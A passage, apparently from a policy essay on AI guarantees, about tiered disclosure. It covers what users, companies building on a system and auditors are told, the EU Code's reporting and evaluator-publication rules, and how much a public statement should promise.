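| Users and the public | The property, the covered region in ordinary terms, all known types of exclusion, and what would void the guarantee | Certificates and vote shares for individual inputs, and details of unrepaired flaws |
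| Companies that build on the system | Also the exact version, every assumption they have to establish, and which updates are safe | Details of unrepaired flaws that they can't do anything about |
| Auditors and regulators | Everything, including code, test records and unrepaired flaws | Nothing relevant to the guarantee |

The EU's Code partly works this way. Signatories have to give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security law, but they can use a secure channel instead of publishing the reports. The Code also protects independent evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure rules. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days after learning of them. Longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publication would significantly increase the risk.

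A fixed delay before disclosing a gap gives developers time to close it and prevents them from hiding it indefinitely, but the delay may be too long for users who are already exposed. Developers can still warn these users during the delay that a type of protection has failed, without explaining how to exploit the failure.

Tiered disclosure could also repeat the problem with the Windows certificate, when the public saw the announcement without the limits that experts knew about. A shorter statement can leave out version numbers, formulas and the location of an unrepaired flaw, but it should never promise more than the full one. Microsoft's press release could easily have included the phrase "evaluated for networks under a single management".
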